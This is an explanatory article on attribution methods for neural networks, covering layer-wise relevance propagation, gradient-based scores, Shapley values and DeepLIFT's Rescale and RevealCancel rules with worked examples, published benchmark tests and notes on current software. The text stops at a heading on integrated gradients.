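# DeepLIFT, L2X and other methods for finding the neurons and features that influence a neural network's output

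## Attribution scores and layer-wise relevance propagation

An attribution method explains one output of a trained neural network, such as an image classifier's score for "cat". It assigns a number, called an attribution score, to each input feature (such as a pixel, word or table column) or to each neuron inside the network. The score measures how much that feature or neuron contributed to the output, and is positive if it raised the output and negative if it lowered it.

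In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, Koenen and Wright (2023) trained a small network to predict a city's daily bicycle rentals from the weather and the calendar. For one day, the network predicted 1,416 fewer rentals than its average prediction for a set of comparison days. An attribution method divided this difference among the features. Temperature, which was 8.18 °C that day against an average of 15.28 °C, contributed a good deal.

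Researchers now use attribution scores to change how models behave, as well as to inspect them. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) lists recent work that uses the scores to correct vision models that rely on spurious cues, and to steer a language model's text toward its instructions. A wrong score does more damage in these uses than in a visualization, because the next step of the procedure depends on it.

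### Neurons, passes and gradients

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, which are small units of arithmetic. A neuron takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function g to the total. The result is the neuron's activation, and it serves as an input to the next layer. If xᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢⱼ the weight on its connection to neuron j, then

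zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ,  zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ,  xⱼ = g(zⱼ).

A common choice for g is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −1, and no bias has products 6 and −1, which total 5, so its activation is 5.

The forward pass computes all the activations in order, from input to output. In a classifier, it ends with one score per class, the logit, which a final function (a softmax, or a sigmoid for a yes-or-no question) turns into a probability. Attribution methods usually explain the logit. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) show why in *Not Just A Black Box*, using a sigmoid applied to the sum of two inputs. The sigmoid gives 0.5 when both inputs are 0, and it can never exceed 1. If the first input is 100 and the second is 0, the first gets credit for the whole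 rise of 0.5. If both are 100, the output is practically the same and each gets 0.25. The first input's score has halved although its value hasn't changed, whereas its score measured on the logit is 100 in both cases.

The backward pass runs in the other direction, from the chosen output down to the input. It usually computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes under a tiny change in each input. It uses the chain rule to compute each layer's derivatives from those of the layer above, so a single pass yields all of them. For the example neuron, the gradient consists of the two weights, 3 and −1.

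### Gradient and gradient×input

For a linear model, attribution is easy. If the output is β₀ + x₁β₁ + … + x_dβ_d, then feature i contributes xᵢβᵢ. Attribution uses this product because it describes the feature's effect for a particular input, whereas the coefficient βᵢ alone describes its effect in general.

Networks are not linear, so their outputs can be split in many defensible ways. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method makes assumptions, so a score means something only together with the choices behind it. One of those choices is the reference, a neutral input, such as a black image, that the method compares with the actual input. Many methods also aim for completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the network's output on the actual input minus its output on the reference.

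The oldest approach for deep networks uses the gradient as the score. It requires only one backward pass, but it measures sensitivity rather than contribution. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this failure, called saturation, with a tiny network whose output equals the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and stays at 1 from there on. When both inputs are 1, the gradient for each is zero, even though setting both to zero would reduce the output to zero.

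Gradient×input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature. The reasoning behind it is a first-order Taylor expansion, the straight-line approximation of a function around a point. Extended from x down to the all-zero input, the line gives

f(x) − f(0) ≈ Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ,

and each term on the right is one feature's score. The example neuron gets 3 × 2 = 6 and −1 × 1 = −1, which add up to its output. Where the function bends, the sum can go wrong. For f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), both derivatives are 1, so gradient×input hands out 1 + 1 = 2 when there is only an output of 1 to explain. Saturation defeats it too, since zero times anything is zero.

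### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts with the output value f(x) and redistributes it backward, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input. They call the redistributed quantity relevance, and an input feature's relevance is its attribution score. LRP works on a trained network without retraining and needs one forward pass and one modified backward pass.

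The governing principle is conservation: the relevance in each layer adds up to the same total, f(x). *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) compares this to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, under which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. The basic rule gives each input of neuron j a share of the neuron's relevance Rⱼ in proportion to what that input added to the total:

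Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ.

A neuron that feeds several others receives a share of relevance from each, and its own relevance is the sum of these shares. Suppose the example neuron's relevance equals its activation, 5. The first input then receives (6/5) × 5 = 6 and the second (−1/5) × 5 = −1. The first share is larger than 5 because the second is negative and the two must sum to 5. Gradient×input gave the same scores for this neuron, and under certain conditions the two methods agree across whole networks.

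Signed scores are useful when an input contains evidence both for and against a label. In 2015, Bach and colleagues examined why a small network for classifying handwritten digits rejected the label "6" for a picture of a 2. The lower part of the 2 received strongly positive relevance for "6", since the two digits look alike there. The arc at the top, which a 6 lacks, received enough negative relevance to outweigh the positive relevance.

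Two complications led to further rules. First, the bias receives a share of the relevance. If the example neuron has a bias of 1, its total rises to 6; the inputs still receive 6 and −1, and the remaining 1 stays with the bias and never reaches the input. The second, more troublesome complication is that the shares become very large when positive and negative products nearly cancel, because zⱼ is then close to zero. If the second weight is −5.9 and there is no bias, the total is 0.1, so a relevance of 1 splits into 60 and −59.

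The ε rule tames this by adding a small constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ. With ε = 0.1 the two shares become 30 and −29.5. They now add up to 0.5, which means that the stabiliser has absorbed half of the relevance. The αβ rule avoids the cancellation by normalising positive and negative products separately:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0.

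Here zᵢⱼ⁺ is the positive part of a product, zᵢⱼ⁻ is the size of its negative part, and zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the corresponding sums over all inputs and the bias. This is the form in current use, and *EVO-LRP* (2025) lists it with the other rules. The 2015 paper puts a plus sign between the two terms and requires α + β = 1, which is equivalent once the sign of β is flipped. With α = 2 and β = 1, the inputs of the original example neuron receive relevance scores of 10 and −5. With α = 1 and β = 0, they receive 5 and 0, so the explanation no longer shows the negative evidence.

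So the same neuron can yield scores of 6 and −1, 10 and −5, or 5 and 0. Every pair adds up to 5, which shows that conservation is a weak constraint. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of conditions that many procedures can meet, and they gave a counterexample in which a rule conserves relevance but gives meaningless scores. That rule divides relevance by the absolute size of each product. Applied to the example neuron, it would give the inputs about 4.3 and 0.7, a positive score for the second input even though it lowered the neuron's output. In practice, users choose rules by experience and mix them. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* applies the ε rule near the output, a rule that favours positive weights (LRP-γ) in the middle layers, and a third rule near the input.

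LRP remains in use on much larger models. Because relevance passes through every hidden neuron, the method scores neurons as well as features. *CRANE* (2026) uses it to estimate how much individual neurons in multilingual language models contribute to output in a given language. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies a version of LRP called AttnLRP to score tokens (small units of input) in models that handle images as well as text. These models are transformers, for which LRP needs special rules. For each input, a transformer computes how strongly one token draws on another (attention), and it rescales each token's values by their own mean and variance (layer normalisation). *Playing the Network Backward* notes that both operations break conservation. Some remedies treat the attention weights and the scaling as constants during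 the backward pass, while AttnLRP propagates relevance through the attention calculation too.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Choosing among the many rules by how good their heatmaps look is a mistake, because an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Faithfulness is how well the scores match what drives the model's output, while plausibility is how sensible the explanation looks to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating the two. They rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness because people who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation.

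They extend the warning to tests of whether explanations help people make decisions. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

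Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass. The maps it produces for image classifiers look much the same when random numbers replace the network's weights. Sarpong and Commey, who report this result from Adebayo and colleagues, conclude that such a map cannot by itself support strong claims about a particular model.

Researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly because they have no true list of reasons to compare with. They rely on proxies, such as deleting the top-scoring words and checking whether the model's confidence falls. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg advised treating faithfulness as a matter of degree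 and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value has a stronger theoretical justification than the other scores. In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed it as a way to divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. For a network, the players are the features and the payoff is the output. We switch the features from their reference values to their actual values one at a time and record how much the output changes with each switch. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders of switching the features.

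For the example neuron with a reference of zeros, the features can be added in two orders. If the first feature is added first, the output rises from 0 to 6, and adding the second lowers it to 5. If the second is added first, the total is −1 and the ReLU keeps the output at 0; adding the first then raises it to 5. Averaging over the two orders gives the first feature a Shapley value of (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5 and the second (−1 + 0)/2 = −0.5, whereas LRP's basic rule gave 6 and −1. Both calculations are correct, but LRP splits the total at the actual input, while the Shapley value also accounts for the ReLU's output when one feature is missing. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where gradient×input overshot, each feature gets ½.

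With d features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The factor in front is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. Shapley proved that no other division satisfies four conditions at once: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable features score the same, a feature that never changes anything scores zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of payoffs are the same weighted sum of the separate scores.

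Computing an exact Shapley value takes 2^d evaluations of v, which is over a million for 20 features. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, but a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784, one per pixel. The theorem also doesn't specify how to represent an absent feature. Setting it to zero, replacing it with an average and drawing it at random from other data can all produce different Shapley values for the same prediction.

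### The alternatives to LRP

The main alternatives to LRP differ in how much access to the model they require, and this often determines which ones a user can apply. LRP needs every weight and activation. If a company offers its model only through a web service, users can't access either, so they are limited to methods that work from the model's outputs.

| Family | How it obtains scores | What it needs from the model |
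|---|---|---|
| Propagation against a reference (DeepLIFT) | Passes differences from a reference input back through the layers | Its internals: weights and activations |
| Path integration (integrated gradients) | Adds up gradients at points between the reference and the input | Its gradients |
| Sampling (KernelSHAP, LIME) | Runs the model on many partly masked copies of the input | Only its outputs |
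| Trained selection (L2X) | Trains a second network to pick out the features that matter | Its outputs on a training set; also its gradients if the training signal runs through the model |

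## DeepLIFT: contributions measured against a reference input

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) is the most similar to LRP of these alternatives. Both methods pass scores back through the layers, but LRP divides up the output itself, whereas DeepLIFT divides up the difference between the output on the actual input and the output on a reference input. Shrikumar and colleagues published a first version in 2016 and replaced it in a 2017 paper with the rules now called DeepLIFT.

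A score therefore has to be interpreted relative to the reference. Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, the code page of the group that developed the method, explains that a negative score means the feature helped move the output below its reference value, not that the feature is unimportant. Unimportant features have scores near zero.

### Reference activations and completeness

The user first chooses the reference input. For images of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used an all-black image, because black is the background of the digits. Other kinds of data offer no such obvious candidate. An ordinary forward pass on the reference then gives every neuron in the network a reference activation. If x is a neuron's activation on the actual input and x⁰ is its reference activation, its difference-from-reference is

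Δx = x − x⁰.

Now take a target neuron t, usually the logit of a class, and a layer of neurons x₁, …, xₙ that together determine t. DeepLIFT gives each of them a contribution C(xᵢ, t), and the contributions satisfy

Σᵢ C(xᵢ, t) = Δt.

This is the completeness property, known in DeepLIFT as "summation-to-delta". It holds at every layer, much as LRP's relevance adds up to the same total at every layer. The contributions at the input layer are the attribution scores.

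The example neuron used earlier has inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −1 and no bias, so its activation is 5. Against a reference of (0, 0), the difference is 5 and the inputs contribute 6 and −1, as under LRP's basic rule. Against a reference of (1, 1), the reference activation is 2, so the difference is 3. The first input, which is 1 above its reference value, contributes all 3, and the second contributes nothing because it equals its reference value.

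DeepLIFT assigns no contribution to biases. Adding a bias of 1 to the neuron raises its activation from 5 to 6, and its activation on the (0, 0) reference from 0 to 1. The difference is still 5, and DeepLIFT attributes all of it to the inputs, whereas LRP attributed 1 unit to the bias.

### Multipliers and their chain rule

Most neurons affect the output only through the layers above them, so DeepLIFT needs a way to combine contributions across layers. It does this with multipliers. The multiplier of x with respect to t is the contribution per unit of difference:

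m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx.

Like a derivative, a multiplier is a change in output divided by a change in input, but it uses the whole difference between the reference and the actual input instead of an infinitesimally small change.

Suppose that inputs xᵢ feed a hidden layer of neurons yⱼ, which in turn feed an output z. DeepLIFT combines the multipliers with a chain rule of the same form as the one for derivatives:

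m(xᵢ, z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, z).

This choice preserves completeness. Multiplying both sides by Δxᵢ and summing over all the inputs makes the right side include, for each hidden neuron yⱼ, the sum of Δxᵢ · m(xᵢ, yⱼ) over i. This sum is the total contribution to yⱼ, which equals Δyⱼ if completeness holds for that layer. The right side then becomes the sum of Δyⱼ · m(yⱼ, z) over the hidden layer, which equals Δz for the same reason. Contributions that add up across each layer therefore also add up across the whole network, so the method needs rules only for single layers.

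### The Linear and Rescale rules

A neuron computes a weighted sum and then applies a nonlinear function, and DeepLIFT treats these two steps separately. The Linear rule covers the weighted sum y = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. It also applies to convolutional layers, which use the same small set of weights at every position of the input. Because Δy = Σᵢ wᵢΔxᵢ, each input contributes wᵢΔxᵢ, and its multiplier is the weight wᵢ. For this step, the multiplier equals the gradient, since the derivative of y with respect to xᵢ is also wᵢ.

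They part at the nonlinear function y = f(x), such as a ReLU or a sigmoid. This step has only one input, so completeness requires that input to contribute all of Δy. The Rescale rule therefore sets

m(x, y) = Δy / Δx.

On a graph of f, the Rescale multiplier is the slope of the straight line from the reference point to the actual point, while the derivative is the slope of the curve at the actual point. If a ReLU is active on the reference input but inactive on the actual input, its derivative at the actual input is zero but its multiplier isn't.

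When Δx is close to zero, the ratio becomes numerically unstable. The straight line then approaches the tangent, so the rule uses the derivative instead. In Captum, a widely used PyTorch library, *DeepLift* makes this switch by default when Δx is below 10⁻¹⁰, while the genomics library tangermeme switches at 10⁻⁶.

Computing the scores takes a forward pass on the actual input, a forward pass on the reference and one backward pass. Captum runs the two forward passes together in one batch. For the backward pass, it uses the framework's ordinary gradient computation but replaces the derivative of each nonlinear function with Δy/Δx. This produces one multiplier per input feature, and multiplying each by the feature's difference-from-reference gives the scores. The backward pass also produces multipliers for the hidden neurons it goes through, so the method can score those too.

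### Saturation

The saturated network from the 2017 paper, in which gradients failed, shows the rules at work. It has two inputs, i₁ and i₂, and computes

h = max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂),  y = 1 − h.

Let the input be (1, 1) and the reference (0, 0), and let z be the total inside the ReLU. The table shows the computation step by step, starting from the inputs.

| Quantity | On the reference | On the input | Difference | Multiplier for the step above |
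|---|---|---|---|---|
| i₁ (i₂ is the same) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 (its weight in z) |
| z = 1 − i₁ − i₂ | 1 | −1 | −2 | (−1) / (−2) = 0.5 |
| h = max(0, z) | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 (its weight in y) |
| y = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 | |

The chain rule gives each input a multiplier of (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Each input is 1 above its reference value, so each scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the output's increase of 1.

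The other methods assign no importance to either input. The gradient is zero because the ReLU is inactive at (1, 1). Removing one feature at a time doesn't change the output either. With i₁ at 0 and i₂ still at 1, z is 0, so h is 0 and y remains 1. Under LRP's basic rule, all of the output's relevance goes to the bias in y = 1 − h because the product of h and its weight is 0, so none reaches the inputs.

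In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues had made the same point with a hidden ReLU that is inactive on the actual input but still carries information because it was active on the reference. Its activation is 2 on the reference and 0 on the actual input, where both features are −1, and the output falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The gradient is again zero, while DeepLIFT divides the 0.4 decrease between the two features, assigning them about −0.13 and −0.27.

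### The jump at a threshold

Gradients are also discontinuous at a ReLU's threshold, so a small change in an input can cause a large change in its score. For example, suppose a single ReLU has a bias of −10, so that y = max(0, x − 10). At x = 9.99 the neuron is inactive, and gradient×input gives x a score of 0. At x = 10.01 the derivative is 1 and the score jumps to 10.01, although the output has risen only from 0 to 0.01, because the score for x doesn't include the bias of −10.

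With a reference of 0, Rescale gives a multiplier of 0.01/10.01, or about 0.001. Multiplying this by the input's difference from the reference, 10.01, gives a score of 0.01, which equals the rise in the output. The score increases continuously as x grows further.

Biases cause the problem in both examples. Without them, an all-zero reference gives every neuron in a ReLU network a reference activation of zero. The Rescale ratio is then y/x, which equals the ReLU's derivative: 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it is inactive. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) notes that Rescale with a zero reference gives the same scores as gradient×input in bias-free ReLU networks.

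LRP's basic rule reduces to gradient×input even in networks with biases, as Shrikumar and colleagues proved in 2016 for piecewise linear activations such as the ReLU. In a chain of three neurons with activations a₁, a₂ and a₃ and weights w₁₂ and w₂₃, the first neuron receives the relevance

(a₁w₁₂ / a₂) · (a₂w₂₃ / a₃) · R₃.

The middle activation a₂ cancels. If the final relevance R₃ equals the output a₃, the two cancel as well, leaving a₁ · w₁₂w₂₃, where the product of the weights is the gradient. The proof requires each denominator to include the bias, and it does not cover the αβ rule.

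### Where Rescale misleads

Rescale multiplies everything that enters a nonlinear function by the same factor. This hides cases in which a positive and a negative term cancel each other. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with the minimum of two numbers, which a small network can compute as

min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂).

Suppose the network computes i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂), with inputs i₁ = 5 and i₂ = 2 and reference (0, 0). The ReLU receives 5 − 2 = 3 and passes it on unchanged, so the output is 5 − 3 = 2. The Rescale multiplier is 3/3 = 1, so i₁ contributes 5 to the ReLU's output and i₂ contributes −2. Since the network subtracts the ReLU's output from i₁, the contribution of i₁ to the final output is 5 − 5 = 0 and that of i₂ is 0 − (−2) = 2.

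The smaller input gets all the credit, even though setting either input to zero would reduce the output to zero. A small change in the inputs can also reverse the split. For inputs of 5 and 4.9, the second input scores 4.9 and the first scores 0, and swapping the values swaps the scores. Gradient×input gives the same scores. Integrated gradients do too, because they add up gradients along a straight line from the reference to the input, and i₂ is the smaller input all the way along the line from (0, 0) to (5, 2).

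Rescale wrongly treats the −2 from i₂ as a fixed reduction in the ReLU's output, but i₂ reduces the output only because i₁ is present. If i₁ were 0, the total would be −2 and the ReLU would output 0, just as it would without i₂.

### The RevealCancel rule

RevealCancel, the 2017 paper's remedy, considers the positive and negative terms separately. It adds up all the positive contributions to the total x to get Δx⁺ and all the negative ones to get Δx⁻. It then measures what each group does to the output y = f(x), once with the other group absent and once with it present, and averages the two results:

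Δy⁺ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

Each group gets its own multiplier, Δy⁺/Δx⁺ for the positive terms and Δy⁻/Δx⁻ for the negative ones.

For the minimum of 5 and 2, x⁰ is 0, Δx⁺ is 5 and Δx⁻ is −2. The positive group raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 5 when it acts alone, and from 0 to 3 when it is added after the negative group, so Δy⁺ = ½ × 5 + ½ × 3 = 4. The negative group changes nothing when it acts alone, because the ReLU's output is already 0, but lowers the output from 5 to 3 when it is added after the positive group, so Δy⁻ = ½ × 0 + ½ × (−2) = −1. The two contributions sum to 3, as completeness requires. The final subtraction gives i₁ a score of 5 − 4 = 1 and i₂ a score of 0 − (−1) = 1, which splits the output of 2 evenly between them.

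These are also the Shapley values for this function. Whichever input is added second raises the minimum from 0 to 2, so each input contributes 1 on average over the two orders. For the example neuron with products 6 and −1, RevealCancel also gives the Shapley values computed earlier, 5.5 and −0.5, whereas Rescale gives 6 and −1. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes Δy⁺ and Δy⁻ as the Shapley values of the two groups.

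RevealCancel needs little computation because it treats the inputs as two groups. A neuron with d inputs has 2^d possible sets of present inputs, but RevealCancel evaluates the function at only four points: with neither group, with each group alone, and with both. Within a group it divides the credit in proportion, as Rescale does, so it can miss interactions between inputs that push in the same direction. For example, a ReLU with a bias of −4 and inputs of 5 and 2, each with weight 1, outputs 3. The Shapley values are 2 and 1, because the first input alone would produce an output of 1 and the second alone an output of 0. RevealCancel puts both inputs in the positive group and divides the 3 in the ratio 5 to 2, which gives about 2.14 and 0.86.

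In a deep network, the positive and negative parts must pass through many layers, so the Linear rule needs a way to handle parts that cancel. It assigns each input to a group by the sign of its overall effect, wᵢΔxᵢ. If a hidden neuron has a positive part of 3 and a negative part of −3, its difference-from-reference is zero, so its effect has no sign. A multiplier of zero would satisfy completeness, but it would also stop the neuron from passing scores to the features below it. The rule instead uses half the weight for each group, so both parts continue to carry scores downward.

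### When Rescale is the better choice

RevealCancel can give nonzero scores to the inputs of a neuron that outputs zero on both the reference and the actual input. Suppose a ReLU has a bias of −10, which is also its total input on the reference, and the actual input adds terms of 12 and −8. The total is then −6, so the output is still zero, and Rescale gives both terms a score of zero. RevealCancel takes into account that the positive term alone would have produced an output of 2, and it gives the terms scores of 1 and −1, which sum to zero.

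Those scores are useful if the 12 is real evidence that the −8 suppressed, since Rescale misses it. But if everything below the threshold is noise, the scores of 1 and −1 are noise as well, and Shrikumar and colleagues prefer Rescale. They suggest that the lower layers of convolutional networks for DNA detect short patterns, and that a detector that hasn't fired may have received only inputs that resemble its pattern by chance. They therefore use Rescale on the convolutional layers and RevealCancel on the fully connected layers above, where every neuron receives all the outputs of the layer below. Kundaje Lab's code uses the same combination by default for genomics.

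Max pooling, an operation that passes on only the largest of several activations, needs its own rule. The 2016 paper assigned the whole difference to whichever neuron is largest on the actual input. This can fail when a different neuron was largest on the reference. Suppose two neurons have reference activations of 5 and 3 and actual activations of 1 and 3. The maximum falls from 5 to 3, but the second neuron, now the largest, hasn't changed. Its difference is zero, so no multiplier can give it a contribution of −2. Captum assigns a rise in the maximum to the neuron that is largest on the actual input, and a fall to the one that was largest on the reference, so here the first neuron gets the full −2. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues still listed the treatment of maximum operations as an open question.

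### Logits and the softmax adjustment

DeepLIFT usually explains a logit rather than a probability because, as in the earlier sigmoid example, scores for a saturated probability shrink when more features share the credit. Using the logit creates a different problem in classifiers with several classes. The softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over all classes, so only differences between logits matter. A feature that adds 4 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, but it gets a score of 4 for each class. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the feature's mean contribution over all n classes:

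C′(x, cᵢ) = C(x, cᵢ) − (1/n) Σⱼ C(x, cⱼ).

The feature that added 4 to every class now scores 0 for every class. A feature that contributes 5, 2 and −1 to three classes has a mean contribution of 2, so its adjusted scores are 3, 0 and −3. It is neutral for the second class because it raises that logit by exactly its average contribution. The 2016 version got the same result by changing the network beforehand. For each neuron that feeds the logits, it subtracted the mean of the neuron's outgoing weights from each of those weights, which doesn't change the softmax's output.

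### The 2017 test on handwritten digits

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the method on two small networks. The first classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. It had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer before the softmax, and classified 99.2% of the test images correctly.

The test used the scores to choose which pixels to erase in order to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6. Each pixel's score for the target class was subtracted from its score for the original class, and the pixels with the largest positive differences were erased, up to 157 pixels, or 20% of the image. (The softmax adjustment doesn't affect this ranking, since the mean cancels in the subtraction.) If the scores are good, erasing these pixels should make the network favour the target digit, so the test measured the change in the log-odds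 between the two classes over 1,000 images of the original digit.

On MNIST, DeepLIFT with RevealCancel raised the log-odds of the target class more than gradient×input, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale on various layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient×input, whether computed over 5 intervals or 10. The DeepLIFT paper suggests that this is because saturation and thresholds seldom cause trouble on MNIST. If so, DeepLIFT's lead on this task came from treating positive and negative terms separately, and comparison with a reference contributed little by itself.

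The test erased pixels by turning them black, which was also the reference, so it measured the kind of change that DeepLIFT's scores describe. The choice of black was fair to gradient×input and integrated gradients, which used the same reference (implicitly, for gradient×input), but a test that replaced the pixels with something else might have ranked the methods differently.

### The 2017 test on simulated DNA

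The second network took DNA sequences as input. Regulatory proteins attach to DNA at short patterns called motifs, and biologists use attribution scores to discover which motifs a trained network relies on. There is no complete list of the motifs that matter in real genomes, so Shrikumar and colleagues generated their own sequences. Each was 200 letters long, drawn at random from A, C, G and T with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. They then inserted up to three copies of the motifs of two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither.

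"Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" trained one network on three yes-or-no tasks: whether a DNA sequence contained the GATA1 motif, whether it contained the TAL1 motif, and whether it contained both. For each test sequence, the paper added up the contribution scores at the five places that most resembled each motif. TAL1 motifs should score high on the TAL1 task and low on the GATA1 task, and closer matches should score higher. On the task that required both, each motif should score higher when the other was also present.

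The reference used the background frequencies of the four letters, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, at every position. Gradient×input and guided backpropagation also used this reference, each multiplying its backward signal by the input's difference from it instead of by the raw input.

The threshold problem showed up in practice with gradient×input. Its scores rose suddenly once a match reached a certain strength, then barely differed between good and very good matches. As a result, some weak matches scored too high. Guided backpropagation had the same fault. It also gave TAL1 motifs positive scores on the GATA1-only task, and its scores on the joint task didn't rise when both motifs were present.

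The joint task also exposed the cancellation problem, because an output that should be high only when both motifs are present resembles a minimum. Gradient×input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale on every layer all gave some strong TAL1 matches a total score of zero or less, even in sequences that contained both motifs. Using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer corrected these misses.

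Unlike on MNIST, using RevealCancel on every layer added noise. The best version used RevealCancel on the fully connected layer and Rescale on the two convolutional layers. This fits the idea that convolutional neurons below their threshold reflect only chance resemblances to a motif. When a sequence contained several TAL1 motifs, the copies shared the credit for the motif's presence, so each scored lower than a single copy would have.

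Neither test included LRP. Shrikumar and colleagues used gradient×input instead, citing the 2016 proof that the two methods give the same scores up to a scaling factor. They said they knew of no LRP implementation for graphics processors. The substitution is sound for LRP's basic rule, but the tests didn't cover the αβ rule or the practice of using different LRP rules at different depths, so the results don't show that DeepLIFT beats LRP as people use it now.

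The 2016 paper offers less evidence. Shrikumar and colleagues showed heatmaps for a network trained on 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, and a plot of scores along DNA from a task where the label depended on whether the patterns GATA and CAGATG occurred together. DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns, while gradient×input missed GATA. They did not measure the accuracy of the photograph heatmaps, and heatmaps that look better may be more plausible without being more accurate.

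### A harder DNA test

The 2017 sequences were random letters with motifs inserted at random positions. In living cells, motifs tend to occur in particular combinations and places. Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, built a test that keeps some of this structure. They took 400-letter sequences from regions of the genome that are accessible to proteins in a given cell type and located the known motifs in them. They then shuffled each sequence to destroy any other patterns and put the motifs back in their original places.

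They did this for five cell types and trained two networks on each dataset. For up to 10,000 sequences per cell type, they ranked the positions by the absolute size of their scores and measured how well the ranking separated motif positions from the rest. The comparison included 19 variants of the attribution methods. DeepLIFT tended to come first. In-silico mutagenesis, which changes one letter at a time and records the change in the output, came second.

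This result somewhat weakens the case for RevealCancel. The mixed rules that had done best in 2017 performed about as well as Rescale applied to every layer, and slightly better on one of the two kinds of network. The choice of reference made a larger difference. Shuffled versions of each sequence worked better as references than either all zeros or letter frequencies. Rescale can still fail in principle when the output depends on something like the minimum of the inputs, but this seems to have had little effect on this more realistic data.

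Prakash and colleagues suggest two explanations for why in-silico mutagenesis came second, even though it measures the network's actual response to each change. One is saturation, since changing a single letter may not disrupt a motif enough to affect the output. The other is that some of the implanted motifs may have had no effect on the network, in which case mutagenesis was right to give them low scores and the fault lies in the test. It isn't clear from the results which explanation is right. Two of the three researchers had also developed DeepLIFT, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

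### What current software computes

Most people who run DeepLIFT today use only the Rescale rule. Captum supports no other rule, though RevealCancel is planned for a later release. According to Kundaje Lab, other programs also lack RevealCancel because they work by replacing the derivatives of individual operations, and a rule that treats positive and negative parts separately doesn't fit easily into that scheme. The lab's own code includes RevealCancel, but its developers tested it with TensorFlow 1.14, from 2019. If a recent paper reports "DeepLIFT" scores without naming the rule, they therefore probably come from Rescale, and the 2017 results for RevealCancel don't apply to them.

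Because of completeness, users can check such software by adding up the scores and comparing the total with the change in the output. This doesn't show whether the total is split well among the inputs, because 0 and 2 add up to the minimum's output, and so do 1 and 1. It does catch programming errors, as tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* demonstrates with a network that predicts where the protein GATA2 binds to DNA. For one of the network's outputs, the totals matched to within about one part in ten million. For another, they were off by 0.66 to 1.40, depending on the reference.

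The cause was a custom layer containing a softmax. The library applies Rescale only to nonlinear operations on a list and uses ordinary derivatives for everything else. The custom layer wasn't on the list, so the library treated it as linear. The code for Rescale accepts only operations whose input and output have the same size, so the fix was to separate the nonlinear part of the layer from the sum that follows it, then add that part to the list. The totals then matched again.

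## Integrated gradients and the choice of reference

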